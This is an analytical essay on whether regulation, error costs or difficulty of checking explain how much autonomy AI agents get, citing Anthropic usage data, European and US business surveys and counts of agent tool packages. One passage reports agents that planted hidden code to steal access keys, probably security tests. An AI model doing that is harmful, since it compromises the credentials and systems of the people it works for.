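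Light regulation, easily checked work and errors that do little harm mostly occur together, so a simple correlation cannot separate their effects on autonomy. Suppose autonomy is 8 in programming, 6 in customer service and 4 in medicine, and a researcher rates both regulation and difficulty of checking at 1, 2 and 3 in those fields. Regulation could account for all, half or none of each two-point drop in autonomy, and the data would look the same. Adding more fields would not help if they followed the same pattern. The harm that errors can do may also explain both why a field has stricter rules and why deployers give agents less autonomy there.

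Anthropic's scores can also make risk and autonomy look more opposed than they are, because the company published these groups as examples of unusually high risk or unusually high autonomy. Even so, some examples scored high on both. Agents that planted hidden code to steal access keys scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

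Comparisons within programming are more informative because the law stays roughly the same. Agents had much less autonomy when they installed fixes on live websites than when they monitored systems, which suggests that the harm an error could cause matters even without a regulator. Autonomy also increased with users' experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them had moved from approving each action to watching for problems. Autonomy can therefore vary widely for reasons other than regulation, though regulation may still have an effect in medicine or finance.

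### What companies say holds them back

Surveys can ask companies directly why they do not use AI, but most official surveys cover every kind of AI, from text analysis to robots. According to *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026), from Germany's statistics office, Destatis, 37% of German firms with at least ten workers use AI. Of those, 27% use it to automate workflows or decisions and 5% to move machines autonomously, which is about 10% and 2% of all firms of that size. Companies' reasons for avoiding AI may therefore differ from their reasons for limiting an agent's autonomy.

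The main European survey covers firms with at least ten workers. In its 2021 round, national statistics offices questioned 148,000 of the EU's 1.5 million such firms, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). Statistik Austria (2026) reports that in 2025, 86% of EU firms without AI had never considered using it. The rest could give several reasons for not going ahead:

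| Reason | Share of EU firms without AI |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 8% |
| Data protection concerns | 7% |
| Missing or poor data | 6% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6% |
| Cost | 5% |
| Ethical concerns | 3% |

Legal uncertainty ranks second among firms' reasons for not using AI, ahead of cost. Among medium-sized and large firms it ranks third, behind lack of expertise and data protection (Markeviciute, 2026, *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*). Data protection is also partly a legal concern. Firms could choose both answers, so between 8% and 14% of those without AI cited legal uncertainty, data protection or both. The published results have no figure for unreliability, so they cannot show whether firms worry more about the law or about mistakes.

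The phrase "unclear legal consequences" is also ambiguous. One firm might fear a strict rule, while another might hesitate because no rule establishes who pays when the software makes a mistake. Repealing rules might reassure the first firm but worry the second.

In North Carolina and the German state of Baden-Württemberg, firms with no plans to adopt AI mainly said they had no use for it. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the state's answers to questions about AI that the US Census Bureau added to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. The second most common reason there was not knowing what AI could do. In Baden-Württemberg, the research institute IAW (2026) found that firms also mentioned legal uncertainty, but less prominently.

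Legal concerns rank higher among firms that already use AI. In a survey of Austrian information and consulting businesses by KMU Forschung Austria (2026), 46% named data protection as a problem in using AI and 39% named legal uncertainty, compared with 34% for lack of expertise. Among firms that did not use or plan to use AI, 52% saw no relevance for their business. Companies may notice legal problems only once they have a particular use in mind. A survey of all non-users can therefore understate the effect of rules on firms close to adopting AI.

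Pan and colleagues asked more directly about agents, surveying 306 practitioners and focusing on 86 systems in use or in trials. About 68% of these systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. When 29 respondents ranked their difficulties, 11 put technical performance, including reliability, first. Five chose compliance and user trust, and one chose transparency and governance. This is some of the best evidence that developers limit autonomy mainly because agents make mistakes. But the sample is small, and developers who abandoned a project because of the law would not have a working system to report. In five of the 20 teams interviewed, older systems with their own security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

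The reasons companies give for not using AI can also serve lobbying, and few executives like to admit that their staff lack skills. Lobbyists can also choose which group of firms a percentage is based on. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that 53.61% of EU firms that had considered AI but did not use it cited legal uncertainty. Those firms make up 8% of firms without AI and about 6% of all firms surveyed. All three figures are accurate, but a campaign against the AI Act would probably quote the 53.61%.

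### Europe and the United States

Firms in the EU and the United States seem to use AI at almost the same overall rate, even though the EU has the stricter AI law. About 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025. Between 17% and 20% of U.S. firms did from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The two figures are not directly comparable because the EU survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, while the American one includes very small firms, which use AI less. The United States would probably be ahead if both surveys covered firms of the same sizes. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that scarce capital and skills explain more of Europe's lag than regulation does. That fits the EU survey, where lack of expertise ranked above legal uncertainty as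 an obstacle, though the survey had no question about venture capital.

Agents appear more concentrated in the United States. Stein attributes about half of the downloads of action tools to American internet addresses and about 20% to Western Europe. Lighter American rules could contribute to that gap, but so could the location of the leading AI companies and the download site's largely Western users.

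### Regulated fields that adopted AI early

Finance is the clearest example of agents spreading in a heavily regulated sector. On 3 May 2026, 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The only higher reported rate was in the information sector, at 39.7%. The rate in retail, which is much less regulated, was about 14%, and Modern Distribution Management's *Census* reports that wholesale trade was also below the national average.

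These figures are good evidence that AI adoption can be high in heavily regulated industries and low in lightly regulated ones. Banks and insurers have plenty of digital records and many office tasks, while much of the work in shops and warehouses is physical. But the Census Bureau counted any use of AI, so a bank that used it to summarise documents counted the same as one that let an agent approve loans. Rules could still limit how autonomously agents operate in industries where AI is common.

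In the survey by Pan and colleagues, respondents placed 44% of working agents in finance and banking and 48% in technology. They could choose more than one field. The sample may overrepresent finance, because the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo took part in the research and the survey circulated partly through the researchers' own networks.

Payments offer a more useful comparison because regulation varies within the same field. Stein counted 47 public packages of agent tools that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold growth was close to that of agent tools overall, which grew about 36-fold. The shift among payment tools toward cryptocurrencies, which regulators oversee less closely, is more informative. Cryptocurrency transfers are also harder to reverse than bank payments, so developers worried about costly errors would have moved the other way.

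Lighter oversight is therefore a plausible reason for the shift, but technical convenience is another. A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds, while a bank must by law identify its customer before opening an account, so the difference in convenience is itself partly due to regulation. Evidence that lighter oversight drove the shift would have to come from developers who had a working tool for bank payments but chose cryptocurrency to avoid the rules.

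Stein found medical tools that processed images but none that authorised prescriptions. This fits both explanations, since prescribing requires a licence and a wrong prescription can seriously harm a patient. But American device law also covers image analysis, so it would be an odd choice for developers who only wanted to avoid that law, though some of these tools may be for research.

The EU's high-risk duties for hiring software start in December 2027, which would allow a better test. A company that supplies AI models could compare how often people approve agents' actions in hiring tasks in Europe and the United States before and after that date. The difficulty of checking a CV won't change when the duties begin, so a sudden increase in approvals in Europe alone would suggest that the law caused it. The comparison would need to start many months earlier, because some vendors will change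 their products before they have to.
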